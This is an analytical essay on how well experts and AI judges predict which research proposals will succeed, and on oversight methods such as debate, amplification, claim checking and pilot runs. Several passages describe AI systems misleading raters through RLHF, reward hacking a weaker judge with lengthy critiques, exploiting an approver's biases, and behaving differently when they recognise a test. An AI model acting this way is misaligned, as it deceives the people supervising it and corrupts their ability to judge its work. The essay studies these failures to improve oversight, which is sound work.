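Scoring one idea at a time is hard because the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts to choose the better of two ideas, which seems easier. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for bypassing a language model's safety training, where the published results showed which idea had done better. Twenty-five researchers predicted the winners of 45 pairs on language-model topics, with five researchers for each pair.

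The majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Even the best researcher in each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked out afterwards using the same 45 pairs, reached only 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen's team had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search engine for papers was right on 29 pairs (64.4%).

The difference between the experts and the model is seven pairs. A panel whose true accuracy was 60% would do this badly about one time in 12, so the result doesn't prove that experts are guessing. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction, and Wen and colleagues had chosen a hard set of pairs. On their full test of 1,585 pairs, the same model was right 77% of the time.

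Each expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement among reviewers at a large AI conference. Because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, even five people tossing coins would side with their own majority 69% of the time. So the experts had little shared opinion, and what they shared didn't help them pick the better idea. They were also often wrong about pairs in which the more mathematical idea was the worse one. An approver who can't follow a proposal may be especially likely to mistake its difficulty for depth.

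Wen and colleagues also tested their model on 33 unpublished pairs, each comparing a new idea from Si and colleagues' earlier experiment with an existing method. The model was right on 21 of them, which is encouraging, but no experts judged those pairs.

### Newer models and other sciences

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are old models, and the leading systems of late 2026 write better proposals and predict results better. Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that the best general-purpose models did no better than chance at picking the better ideas unless they were trained for it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models from autumn 2026 without such training. They had AI systems write 288 ideas for improving or worsening a program's score on eight machine-learning tasks, ran the ideas, and compared the changes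 in score with each model's predictions. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a correlation of about 0.7 with the results. The correlation would probably be lower for a laboratory's list of 30 sincere attempts to improve something, because a deliberate mixture of improvements and harmful changes is easier to sort. The study had no human forecasters.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wrote eight new AI research problems and recruited 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An expert or the model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. This repeated until the computing time ran out. Across the eight problems, the best human attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same scores, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37.

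The test differs somewhat from the approver's job. Its problems gave quick feedback, so success depended on learning from results as much as on foresight, and nobody had to judge someone else's plan. Still, an approver of AI research can no longer assume that she is better than the AI at choosing the next experiment. If she replaces its choice with one she prefers, she may well make the research worse.

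In the natural sciences, people and models both predict experimental results poorly. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or a written explanation, so random guessing would usually score far below 50%. Human experts got about 20% right. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26%, though the newest, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old.

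The experts could tell which of their forecasts were likely to be right, but the models could not. Before seeing each answer, the experts rated how predictable the result was without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the result. This ability is valuable to an approver when most of her forecasts are wrong, because she can tell which ones to trust.

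An expert's ability to predict results helps her less with choosing experiments than one might hope, because an experiment whose result she can confidently predict would usually teach her little. If the antibiotic laboratory's proposer suggests checking that boiling kills the bacteria, she can reject the proposal. But she needs help with the remaining proposals, whose results she can't foresee.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six recent models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025. Experts compared some of these with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. They marked the AI proposals down least for presentation and most for expected success, whereas the reviewers in the earlier experiment had expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones. Experts may have become harder to impress,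 but the human ideas here had already held up in experiments and been published, so the AI proposals faced much stronger competition. Nobody carried out the proposals to check the experts' forecasts.

### What scientists favour

Reviewers' consistent errors matter more than their random ones, because a proposer can learn to exploit them. The largest dataset on scientists' preferences comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, a survey that also circulates as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They sent each of the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, five AI-written hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. The 6,749 who replied rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would want to adopt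 them.

The scientists favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated such hypotheses as less novel, but also as more feasible and more likely to be true. Bao and colleagues controlled for all three ratings and found that resemblance still made the scientists more willing to adopt a hypothesis. So a scientist who gave two hypotheses the same ratings would tend to choose the one closer to her own.

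An expert's preference for proposals close to her own work may be partly sensible. She has studied the problem for years, so her own hypothesis is probably better than most, and an idea that suits her equipment and skills takes less effort to pursue. But the preference is a drawback when her job is to make use of an AI that has information she lacks. If the head of an antibiotic laboratory built her career on dormant bacteria, she will tend to favor proposals about dormancy and undervalue the one that would show her to be wrong.

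Likely truth also counted more than twice as much as novelty in the scientists' choices. Biologists and medical researchers were the most cautious, perhaps because they lose more when an experiment fails. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the AI's ideas, even though both groups rated the ideas' quality about the same. The survey didn't follow up on the hypotheses to see which were true, so these preferences can't be called mistakes. But a proposer that learned from these scientists' choices would please them by offering safe variations on their published work.

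### When reviewers disagree

Committees usually approve research plans by combining several opinions. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues imitated a small grant panel in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026). For each of eight real projects, a specialist and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote a one-page plan. Four physicists then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. Like most panel members, they knew the general area but not always the specific topic.

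The physicists rated the human plans 3.52 on average and the AI plans 3.51. They recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, often because an AI plan looked too tidy or cited no papers. But the same feature could suggest a human author to one physicist and a machine to another, and they often disagreed about quality too. Since nobody carried out the plans, the nearly equal averages could mean that the plans were equally good, or that a single page doesn't contain enough for a non-specialist to judge their quality.

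In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found no agreement among them about which were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers would agree about larger differences in quality, such as between a good application and a hopeless one.

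Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, reached a more favourable conclusion from over 130,000 grants that the same agency had funded. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' earlier records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at applications that panels had placed in the top fifth and found that the scores barely predicted which of these grants would be productive.

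These findings are compatible. Panels' scores contain some information, which shows up in an average over thousands of grants, but they are of little use for choosing between two applications near the cutoff, where most of the difficult decisions are. The favourable result is also limited because citations partly measure attention and nobody knows what the rejected applications would have produced. A grant reviewer can also consider whether the applicant has finished projects before, while an AI that writes 30 proposals in an afternoon has the same record for all of them.

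Disagreement is less of a problem than it looks, provided that each reviewer knows something. Suppose each reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.2 with any other reviewer's scores. The average of *k* such reviewers then has a correlation with the truth of

0.2 × √(*k* / (1 + 0.2(*k* − 1)))

For five reviewers, this is about 0.33. Averaging cancels some of each reviewer's error because much of it isn't shared with the others. If the reviewers' scores correlated at 0.8 with one another, the figure would be only about 0.22, since they would mostly make the same mistakes. A panel whose members agree closely may therefore be little better than a single reviewer.

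### Asking an AI to judge

Laboratories with too many proposals will be tempted to let an AI score them, as Co-Scientist's ranking agent does. Whether AI judges agree with experts seems to depend heavily on the field and the question. Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the hypotheses in their survey, and none of the correlations with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The AI systems rated nearly every hypothesis middling to good. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The scores from the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports similar agreement on AI-written research reports, where an AI judge agreed with the majority of five experts on eight pairs out of ten.

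Training on scientists' ratings also helps. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on their survey. Given two biology hypotheses, the model could then predict which one a scientist would rate higher with 69% accuracy for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for likelihood of being true. They also calculated that two conference reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged full papers, at conferences mostly outside biology, but it suggests that a model can predict a scientist's ratings about as well as one reviewer's judgment predicts another's.

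But copying the experts is only as useful as the experts' judgement. If their scores have a correlation of 0.17 with later outcomes, a model that reproduced those scores perfectly would have the same correlation, though it would cost less.

AI judges also make errors, and these tend to favour AI proposals. In the physics study, two AI reviewers scored the same 32 plans. They gave the human plans about the same marks as the physicists did, but rated the AI plans almost a point higher than the human ones, with the widest gap for clarity and structure. Both reviewers preferred ChatGPT's plans, although one was from a rival company, so the preference seems to be for a style rather than a brand. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found a similar problem when experts and AI judges compared research questions without knowing their source. One AI judge picked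 GPT-5.5's questions as less obvious 82% of the time, while the experts thought that many of them imitated the form of a research gap without being very original.

Telling the judge to be strict doesn't solve this. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave 12 models research proposals that conference reviewers had in effect marked as sound or unsound. With ordinary instructions, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. With harsh instructions, they approved 36% and 20%. The gap between the two rates went from 18 percentage points to 16, so the harsh instructions made the models approve fewer proposals but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

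The proposer's own ranking isn't a safe substitute either. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models read recent papers, propose small follow-up experiments in sets of five and rank each set. A separate AI then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, which is unusual in such studies. The top-ranked experiment was the most valuable in its set more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Other AI systems judged the value, so any errors in their judgments affect the results.

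### Choosing five of 30

The antibiotic laboratory has 30 proposals and money for five. How much its approver contributes depends mainly on *r*, the correlation between her scores and the proposals' true quality. If both follow bell curves, the expected gain from funding her top five instead of five at random is

gain ≈ 1.45 × *r* standard deviations of true quality

The 1.45 is how many standard deviations above the mean the top five in a random sample of 30 from a bell curve lie on average. But these are the top five by her scores, which partly reflect merit and partly error, so multiplying by *r* keeps only the part due to merit.

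An average gain in standard deviations is hard to picture, so the table also gives the number of good proposals among the five, assuming that the best fifth of proposals, or about six of the 30, are worth the money.

| Correlation with true quality | Gain in average quality (standard deviations) | Good proposals among the five, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
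| 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.01 | 2.9 |

At 0.1, the approver finds one more good proposal than a lottery would in every five rounds of funding, which may not justify the time she spends reading. At 0.5, she more than doubles the lottery's result, and almost any amount of reading is worthwhile. The 0.17 that Si and colleagues measured is near the bottom of the table, but its uncertainty ranges from worse than a lottery to slightly better than 0.5.

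Results from pairwise comparisons fit into the same table. If someone picks the better of two random proposals with probability *p*, the bell-curve assumption gives *r* = sin(π(*p* − ½)). An accuracy of 60%, which the best experts reached in the study by Wen and colleagues, corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. The model's 64.4% corresponds to 0.44, and the panel's 48.9% to slightly below zero. These conversions are rough, because the pairs came from the same papers and were not random.

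By the same formula, generating more proposals does little to make up for weak judgement. If the proposer writes 300 proposals and the laboratory still funds five, the 1.45 rises to about 2.4. For an approver whose correlation is 0.1, reading ten times as many proposals adds about 0.1 standard deviations. Raising her correlation to 0.2 would add 0.14 with the original 30, and she can probably read 30 proposals more carefully.

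The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The proposals cost the same, and each one's value doesn't depend on which others the laboratory funds. Near-duplicates break this assumption, because the second experiment on the same idea is worth less than the first.
- The approver is as good at comparing excellent proposals with one another as she is at comparing good ones with bad ones. The grant studies suggest that she isn't, in which case the true gain is smaller.
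- Quality follows a bell curve. In real research a few projects may be worth more than all the others together. An approver who can recognise those is then worth far more than the table suggests, and one who overlooks them is worth far less.
- The proposer hasn't learned what she likes. If it has, a correlation measured on earlier, innocent proposals will be too optimistic.

The last of these matters most in the long run, because a laboratory would normally measure its approver's skill once and then rely on that measurement for years.

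### Success, importance and danger

"Quality" in that calculation covers three things the approver has to estimate: whether an experiment will work, whether the answer would matter, and whether the experiment could hurt anyone. A person can be good at judging one of these and very bad at judging another. A promising and important proposal can also be dangerous. For example, an attempt to breed bacteria that survive every known antibiotic might well succeed and would answer an important question, but it could kill people if the strain escaped.

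Nearly all the evidence is about judging whether a proposal will succeed. Si and colleagues measured whether prompting methods worked, Wen and colleagues measured which of two methods scored higher, and Sehwag and colleagues measured whether people could predict a result. Experts judge success poorly, and for AI research the best models probably now do it better. The small liver study, in which one scientist's two choices both failed, is consistent with this but adds almost no evidence.

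There is less evidence on how well experts judge importance, and it is harder to interpret. Ratings of excitement and novelty are opinions about importance, and citations measure what other scientists paid attention to, so neither establishes what was worth knowing. Judging importance is also partly a choice of priorities rather than a forecast, and an approver can be the right person to make that choice even if she predicts every experimental result wrongly. Poor predictions are a reason to give less weight to her advice about whether a proposal will succeed, but they don't give the AI a better claim to set her priorities.

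None of these studies measured whether experts can spot a dangerous proposal. The physics reviewers did score "risk awareness", but that meant the risk that a project would run late or fail. The low correlations are therefore not evidence that experts judge danger well or badly. Danger may be easier to judge than success, since it often depends on the organism, the quantity and the containment, which a safety officer can read in the protocol without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. It may also be harder, because the worst cases are rare and approvers get almost no practice at recognising them.

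Mistakes also matter more in screening for danger than in choosing good experiments, because one missed danger can outweigh everything else. In choosing experiments, a modest correlation between experts' judgements and the results still brings a modest gain, and the laboratory can make up for a bad choice the next year. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would breed a dangerous strain, and an approver recognises nine out of ten such proposals but wrongly flags one harmless proposal in 20. Over 1,000 proposals she will raise about 50 false alarms, and there is still a 10% chance that she lets the dangerous one through. She may also start to take the flags less seriously after the first 40 false alarms. A study of approval for safety would have to measure how often approvers miss dangerous proposals and how often they flag harmless ones, which would require thousands of harmless proposals with a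 few dangerous ones hidden among them.

An approver who is better at predicting success can make the laboratory less safe. If the most promising of the 30 experiments is also dangerous, and no one checks separately for danger, an approver whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality will fund it about half the time, compared with one time in six for a lottery.

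## Helping approvers judge proposals beyond their own knowledge

An approver who can't tell which experiments will succeed could get advice from other AI systems, or run a quick test before she decides. Even a small improvement in her accuracy would let her fund more good proposals from the same list. But she may be no better at judging an AI's advice than at judging the proposal.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

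In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that two equally capable AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. In a laboratory, one system would defend a proposal and the other would attack it. If the proposal relied on a one-day colony count, the attacker could object that the drug may be making cells dormant rather than killing them. The approver doesn't have to think of this objection herself, only to see that it is serious and that the defender has no good reply. The method works if false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

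In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

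Debate helped, but it mainly raised misinformed people's accuracy to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores is also small enough to be luck.

An earlier experiment with more judgements had a similar result. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued against judges who were already right, about half of whom then gave up the correct answer. An approver who reads only the proposer's case for an experiment is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

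Neither experiment used research proposals. The researchers already knew which statements were true, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a new experiment will succeed. A debate about a proposal can expose a missing control group or a bad argument, but it can't show how the experiment will turn out. Some automated systems debate research ideas. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), one agent proposes risky hypotheses, another considers whether they are practical, and a third looks for weaknesses. Another program then combines their work into two to four testable hypotheses. No human judges this debate, so it provides no evidence that debate helps approvers.

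A laboratory might get more from a debate by having several scientists read it and vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

A simpler method is to show people an AI's arguments for both answers before they question it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested this with 192 people on hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Seeing arguments for both answers made people less inclined to follow the AI in general. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but didn't clearly improve their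 accuracy overall. The trade-off could still be worthwhile when checking proposals for danger, because wrongly accepting one may do more harm than wrongly rejecting several.

A critic can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this but left less room for complicated objections. A human judge may be less impressed by length but will have other weaknesses.

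Debate may also help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less well as the system grew stronger.

### Checking one claim at a time

An approver who can't judge a whole proposal may be able to have specialists check its parts, and none of them needs to understand the whole plan. She or an AI system first lists the claims that must be true for the experiment to work. A microbiologist can then check whether the chemical blocks the pumps, a statistician whether the sample is large enough, and a safety officer whether the containment suits the organism.

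Small doubts add up quickly. If a proposal depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An approver who finds every step convincing could easily be more confident than that.

The main difficulty is making the list complete. A proposal to count colonies after one day might include correct claims that the drug reduces the count and that the counting machine is accurate, but depend on the unstated and mistaken assumption that a cell with no colony after one day is dead. A proposer who writes the list will leave out any assumption they overlooked, so a separate system or a sceptical colleague should write a second list without seeing the first.

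A long argument can contain a flaw that nobody can locate by checking it piece by piece, even if people suspect that the conclusion is wrong. Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Approvers who reject every long argument will lose some good proposals, but if they accept any argument without a known flaw, the proposer can easily get bad ideas through.

*ScholarEval* (2025) describes a system that uses published research to check whether an idea is sound and, separately, whether it would contribute something new. Its developers collected 117 ideas in AI, biochemistry, neuroscience and ecology, along with expert-validated reviews, and measured how many of the reviewers' points the system covered. Such a system can save an approver a lot of reading. But covering the reviewers' points doesn't establish that the system can predict which ideas will work, since reviewers often can't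 predict that themselves.

### Strengthening the approver along with the proposer

Christiano's amplification scheme would give the approver better AI assistants as the proposer improved. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version called approval-based amplification. It repeats three steps:

1. A person works with the current model, which can answer her questions and help with parts of a hard problem.
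2. With this help, she rates the model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings.
3. The improved model becomes her assistant for the next round.

In the antibiotic laboratory, an early assistant might check whether anyone had already tried the pump-blocking chemical. A later one might notice that the chemical also slows growth, which would make the result hard to interpret. If the later assistant explained this to the approver, she could rate a proposal that she couldn't have judged in the first round.

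The model can be trained to imitate a person who has an AI assistant, instead of to win her approval. Hubinger thinks training for approval could produce a more capable system, since judging ideas is often easier than having them, but it also rewards the model for fooling her. If the model learns to fool her in one round, it becomes her assistant in the next, and she relies on it to judge its own successor.

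Hubinger also points out that a bad idea can earn high approval if it sounds convincing. Developers will notice the problem quickly if such ideas soon fail, but if the failures take years to appear, the system will look better than it is. Drug research is especially prone to this problem because a treatment that works in a dish may fail in patients a decade later.

An older study seemed to show that training on human ratings does make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on signals meant to imitate human ratings, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long text. People accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the model was trained this way and 65% afterwards, although the model had hardly become more accurate. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted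 rose by 18 percentage points.

These figures no longer look reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training setup. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they couldn't reproduce its result. They dispute that these experiments showed that training on ratings can reward a model for misleading people, but they don't dispute that it can.

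The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides better evidence for the same danger, though its judge was an AI. When they trained the model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training with a critic kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

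This supports Christiano's hope that a more capable system can help a weaker judge supervise it. One good objection can sometimes settle whether a mathematical answer is correct, but a research proposal may still fail after every objection to it has been answered. Nobody has yet shown that repeating the three steps keeps a human approver's judgement reliable as the proposer comes to know far more than she does.

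### Forecasts of which idea will work

Some advisers predict a proposal's result without arguing for or against it. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small language model to predict which of two AI research ideas had scored higher on a standard test. They took the ideas from papers on public leaderboards of test scores, and gave the model the research goal and a description of each idea without its results. The trained model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training.

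The 77.1% accuracy was measured on pairs that were easier than random ones, because Mule and colleagues left out pairs whose scores were within 0.8 standard deviations of each other. On a bell curve, about 43% of random pairs are that close, and an approver needs the most help with close decisions. The same accuracy on random pairs would have corresponded to a correlation of about 0.75 with true quality, far better than the human panels managed.

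The main test also used ideas from the same years as the training data, and often from the same leaderboards. A laboratory's proposals may depend on untried methods, for which past rankings are less useful. The model had some success on tests from other fields, so it had learned more than which methods do best on particular leaderboards. But it has not yet been shown that the model can choose among new proposals before people carry them out.

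A second version gives reasons for its predictions but is right only 71.35% of the time. The approver might still prefer it, because she can check its reasons. But the researchers trained this version partly on explanations that GPT-5 had written for pairs it judged correctly, then rewarded the version for choosing the right idea. That training can teach a model to write plausible explanations that don't describe how it made its choice. If the approver can't check the reasons, she may be better off with the more accurate version's forecast and a record of how often that version has been right.

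She should be careful about using either version to train the proposer. As the MONA researchers warned, a predictor that the approver doesn't understand can lead her to reward a trick.

### A model of one researcher's taste

An approver can also have a model make the choices she would make. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an automated research system for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to avoid obstacles. The system could consult kkanbu, a program that stores one researcher's values, opinions and ways of reasoning as a network of linked statements. Other agents queried kkanbu about what to search for, which experiment to try next, what to examine in the results and which analysis tools to keep.

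The researchers ran the system once with kkanbu, the taste model, and once without it, covering 11 lines of research each time. In both runs, the system disproved about three-quarters of its own hypotheses, and the best robot controller came from the run without kkanbu. The system explored ways to adapt a controller after training only in the run with kkanbu, where it also carried lessons from one line of research to another. With only one run of each kind, chance could explain some of these differences.

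A model of an approver's taste could still be useful when she has too many proposals to read. It could find the ones that suit her laboratory's priorities, including some that a general ranking would put near the bottom. But it may also copy her faults, such as a preference for hypotheses that resemble her own. It can't show whether an unfamiliar theory is true, because it is based only on what she has told it or what it has inferred about her, so she needs another source of information to judge proposals beyond her own knowledge.

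### Running a small pilot first

A small trial can help an approver judge a proposal that is beyond her own knowledge. The laboratory can try a drug on a few dishes of dormant bacteria instead of asking whether it is likely to kill them. The approver doesn't need to understand why the drug should work, provided that she understands the test.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar rule to save computing time. They first ran each experiment with one random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, and ran it with two more only if the first result looked promising. If a lucky first run makes a weak idea look good, the extra runs may correct the mistake, but a good idea with an unlucky first run is not tested again.

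Whether pilots are worthwhile depends largely on their cost. Suppose the antibiotic laboratory can afford five full experiments, and a pilot's result correlates at 0.5 with true quality. The approver's own scores correlate at only 0.17.

| How the laboratory chooses | Full experiments it can still afford | Good proposals among them, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's own scores | 5 | 1.4 |
| Pilots of all 30, costing one full experiment in total | 4 | 1.9 |
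| Pilots of all 30, costing two full experiments in total | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pilots of all 30, costing three full experiments in total | 2 | 1.1 |

Under these assumptions, the pilots are clearly worthwhile only if each costs well under a fifteenth of a full experiment. Computer experiments often meet this limit, but clinical trials usually don't, because even a small one needs patients, staff and months of observation. The laboratory could save money by piloting only ten proposals, but it would then rely on the approver's judgement to pick the ten.

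A pilot must also be able to reveal the flaw. A one-day colony count is as misleading in a small experiment as in a large one, so the pilot would need to keep a few plates for five days. A quick pilot can't reveal a problem that takes years to appear.

Small experiments can still be dangerous. Testing a possibly toxic chemical on a dish of cells exposes nobody to a medical dose, so the danger falls with the size of the experiment. But a bacterium can multiply, so breeding a dangerous strain in one flask may be nearly as risky as breeding it in ten. A pilot can reasonably substitute for judgement when the laboratory can contain the worst result, stop the experiment at any time and tolerate losing everything involved. Before the pilot begins, somebody still has to judge whether those conditions hold.

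The ratings that train the proposer should also exclude pilot results, for the same reason that MONA excludes later results.

### Approving the adviser

An approver who always follows an AI's advice has in effect approved the adviser instead of the proposals. She could ask a second AI to check the first, but then she has to decide whether to trust the second. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar problem. People want AI to help in fields where human judgement is unreliable, but they need that same judgement to find out whether the AI is reliable.

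An approver who does her own research may still be misled. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people searched the web to check an AI's answers and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with an AI had done better than either alone. Part of the advantage seemed to come from people answering the questions they could already answer and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

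An approver can escape the regress when she has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's advice. A forecaster's track record can provide this, at least for common, quick experiments. For rare dangers, the record will usually be too short. An adviser that caught all 30 dangerous proposals in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The record may also mislead her if new proposals differ from the old ones, or if the adviser behaves differently when it recognises a test.

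A second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two advisers each miss 20% of serious flaws, both miss the same flaw 4% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when their blind spots are identical. A copy of the proposer is a particularly weak choice, because the proposer has probably already removed the flaws it could recognise. *AutoResearchClaw* warns that a model tends to confirm its own hypotheses, and it gives agents opposing roles to counter this. A new role can change what an agent looks for, but it doesn't give the agent knowledge the underlying model lacks.

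Using different models seems to help somewhat. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of seven AI judges and gave some of the judges false beliefs about the topic. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In those single-model panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answers about twice as often as outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs.

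But models from different companies can still share a bias. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, the AI reviewers favoured AI-written plans. The preference remained when one reviewer scored all the plans before guessing who had written them. A weaker model that failed to recognise a third of the AI-written plans also favoured them, though by less. So the bias may not depend on an AI reviewer knowing that an AI wrote the plan.

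*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, October 2026) looked for a similar bias when people write proposals with AI help. The study collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which worked with AI and some without. On a five-point scale, GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher on average, while the human reviewers' averages were the same for both groups. The largest difference was in how widely the ideas might apply, where GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher and the humans rated them 0.16 points lower.

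This is weaker evidence of bias than the physics study provides. The difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the humans' was only marginally significant when Chen and colleagues compared whole proposals (*p* = 0.059). The two kinds of team also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have preferred some of the questions. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and the researchers reported this comparison for no other AI judge. Still, even a small bias could matter near the cutoff for funding, and a laboratory that used such a judge to train its proposer would reinforce the bias.

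Some funders already restrict AI advice. Liu and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. This ban avoids the bias but also rules out useful criticism. A laboratory could instead put every proposal into the same plain format before an AI reviews it. It could also give the reviewing AI information the proposer lacked, such as records of the laboratory's failed experiments.

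For dangerous research, the laboratory could let any adviser stop a proposal until a person investigates, but let no adviser approve one. A biased adviser could then waste the approver's time but could not get a dangerous experiment approved. This rule would cause more false alarms. If three independent advisers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless proposals, they will stop about 14% of them in total, and the approver will have to decide which warnings to overrule.

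## Carrying out only what was approved

Once an approver has chosen experiments, a person or a machine has to run them as she agreed. If a machine runs them, she must decide how much each approval covers. She could approve every action, such as moving a plate or injecting a sample. She could approve whole experiments, or a plan for several. Or she could approve limits, such as a list of materials, a method, a budget and a goal, and let the system choose experiments within them.

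### Ten hours of review or one

Suppose the antibiotic laboratory buys a robot that runs 40 experiments a day, with 20 actions in each. The review times below are guesses, but they differ by enough that the comparison holds even if they are somewhat wrong.

| What the approver signs | Review time for one day's work | What she leaves to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Each action, at 1 minute | 13 hours 20 minutes | Nothing after the proposal |
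| Each experiment, at 15 minutes | 10 hours | The separate actions |
| A plan with the experiments in ten groups, at 15 minutes a group | 2 hours 30 minutes | The actions and the small differences within a group |
| Limits for the day | 1 hour | Which 40 experiments to run, and in what order |

Approving each experiment would take ten hours of careful review a day, which nobody can sustain, so the approver would either slow the robot down or start approving without reading. The robot would also sit idle while the approver slept. Approving limits instead takes an hour, or 12 minutes a day if the limits last a working week, but the robot then makes 40 decisions a day by itself.

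To approve limits, she mainly has to find the worst experiment they permit and decide whether she could accept it. She can often do that without predicting any result, whereas approving a single experiment requires her to judge whether it is worth running, which experts do poorly. If the limits allow only a harmless strain, the worst case is a wasted day, but if they allow any strain in the freezer, it could be an outbreak.

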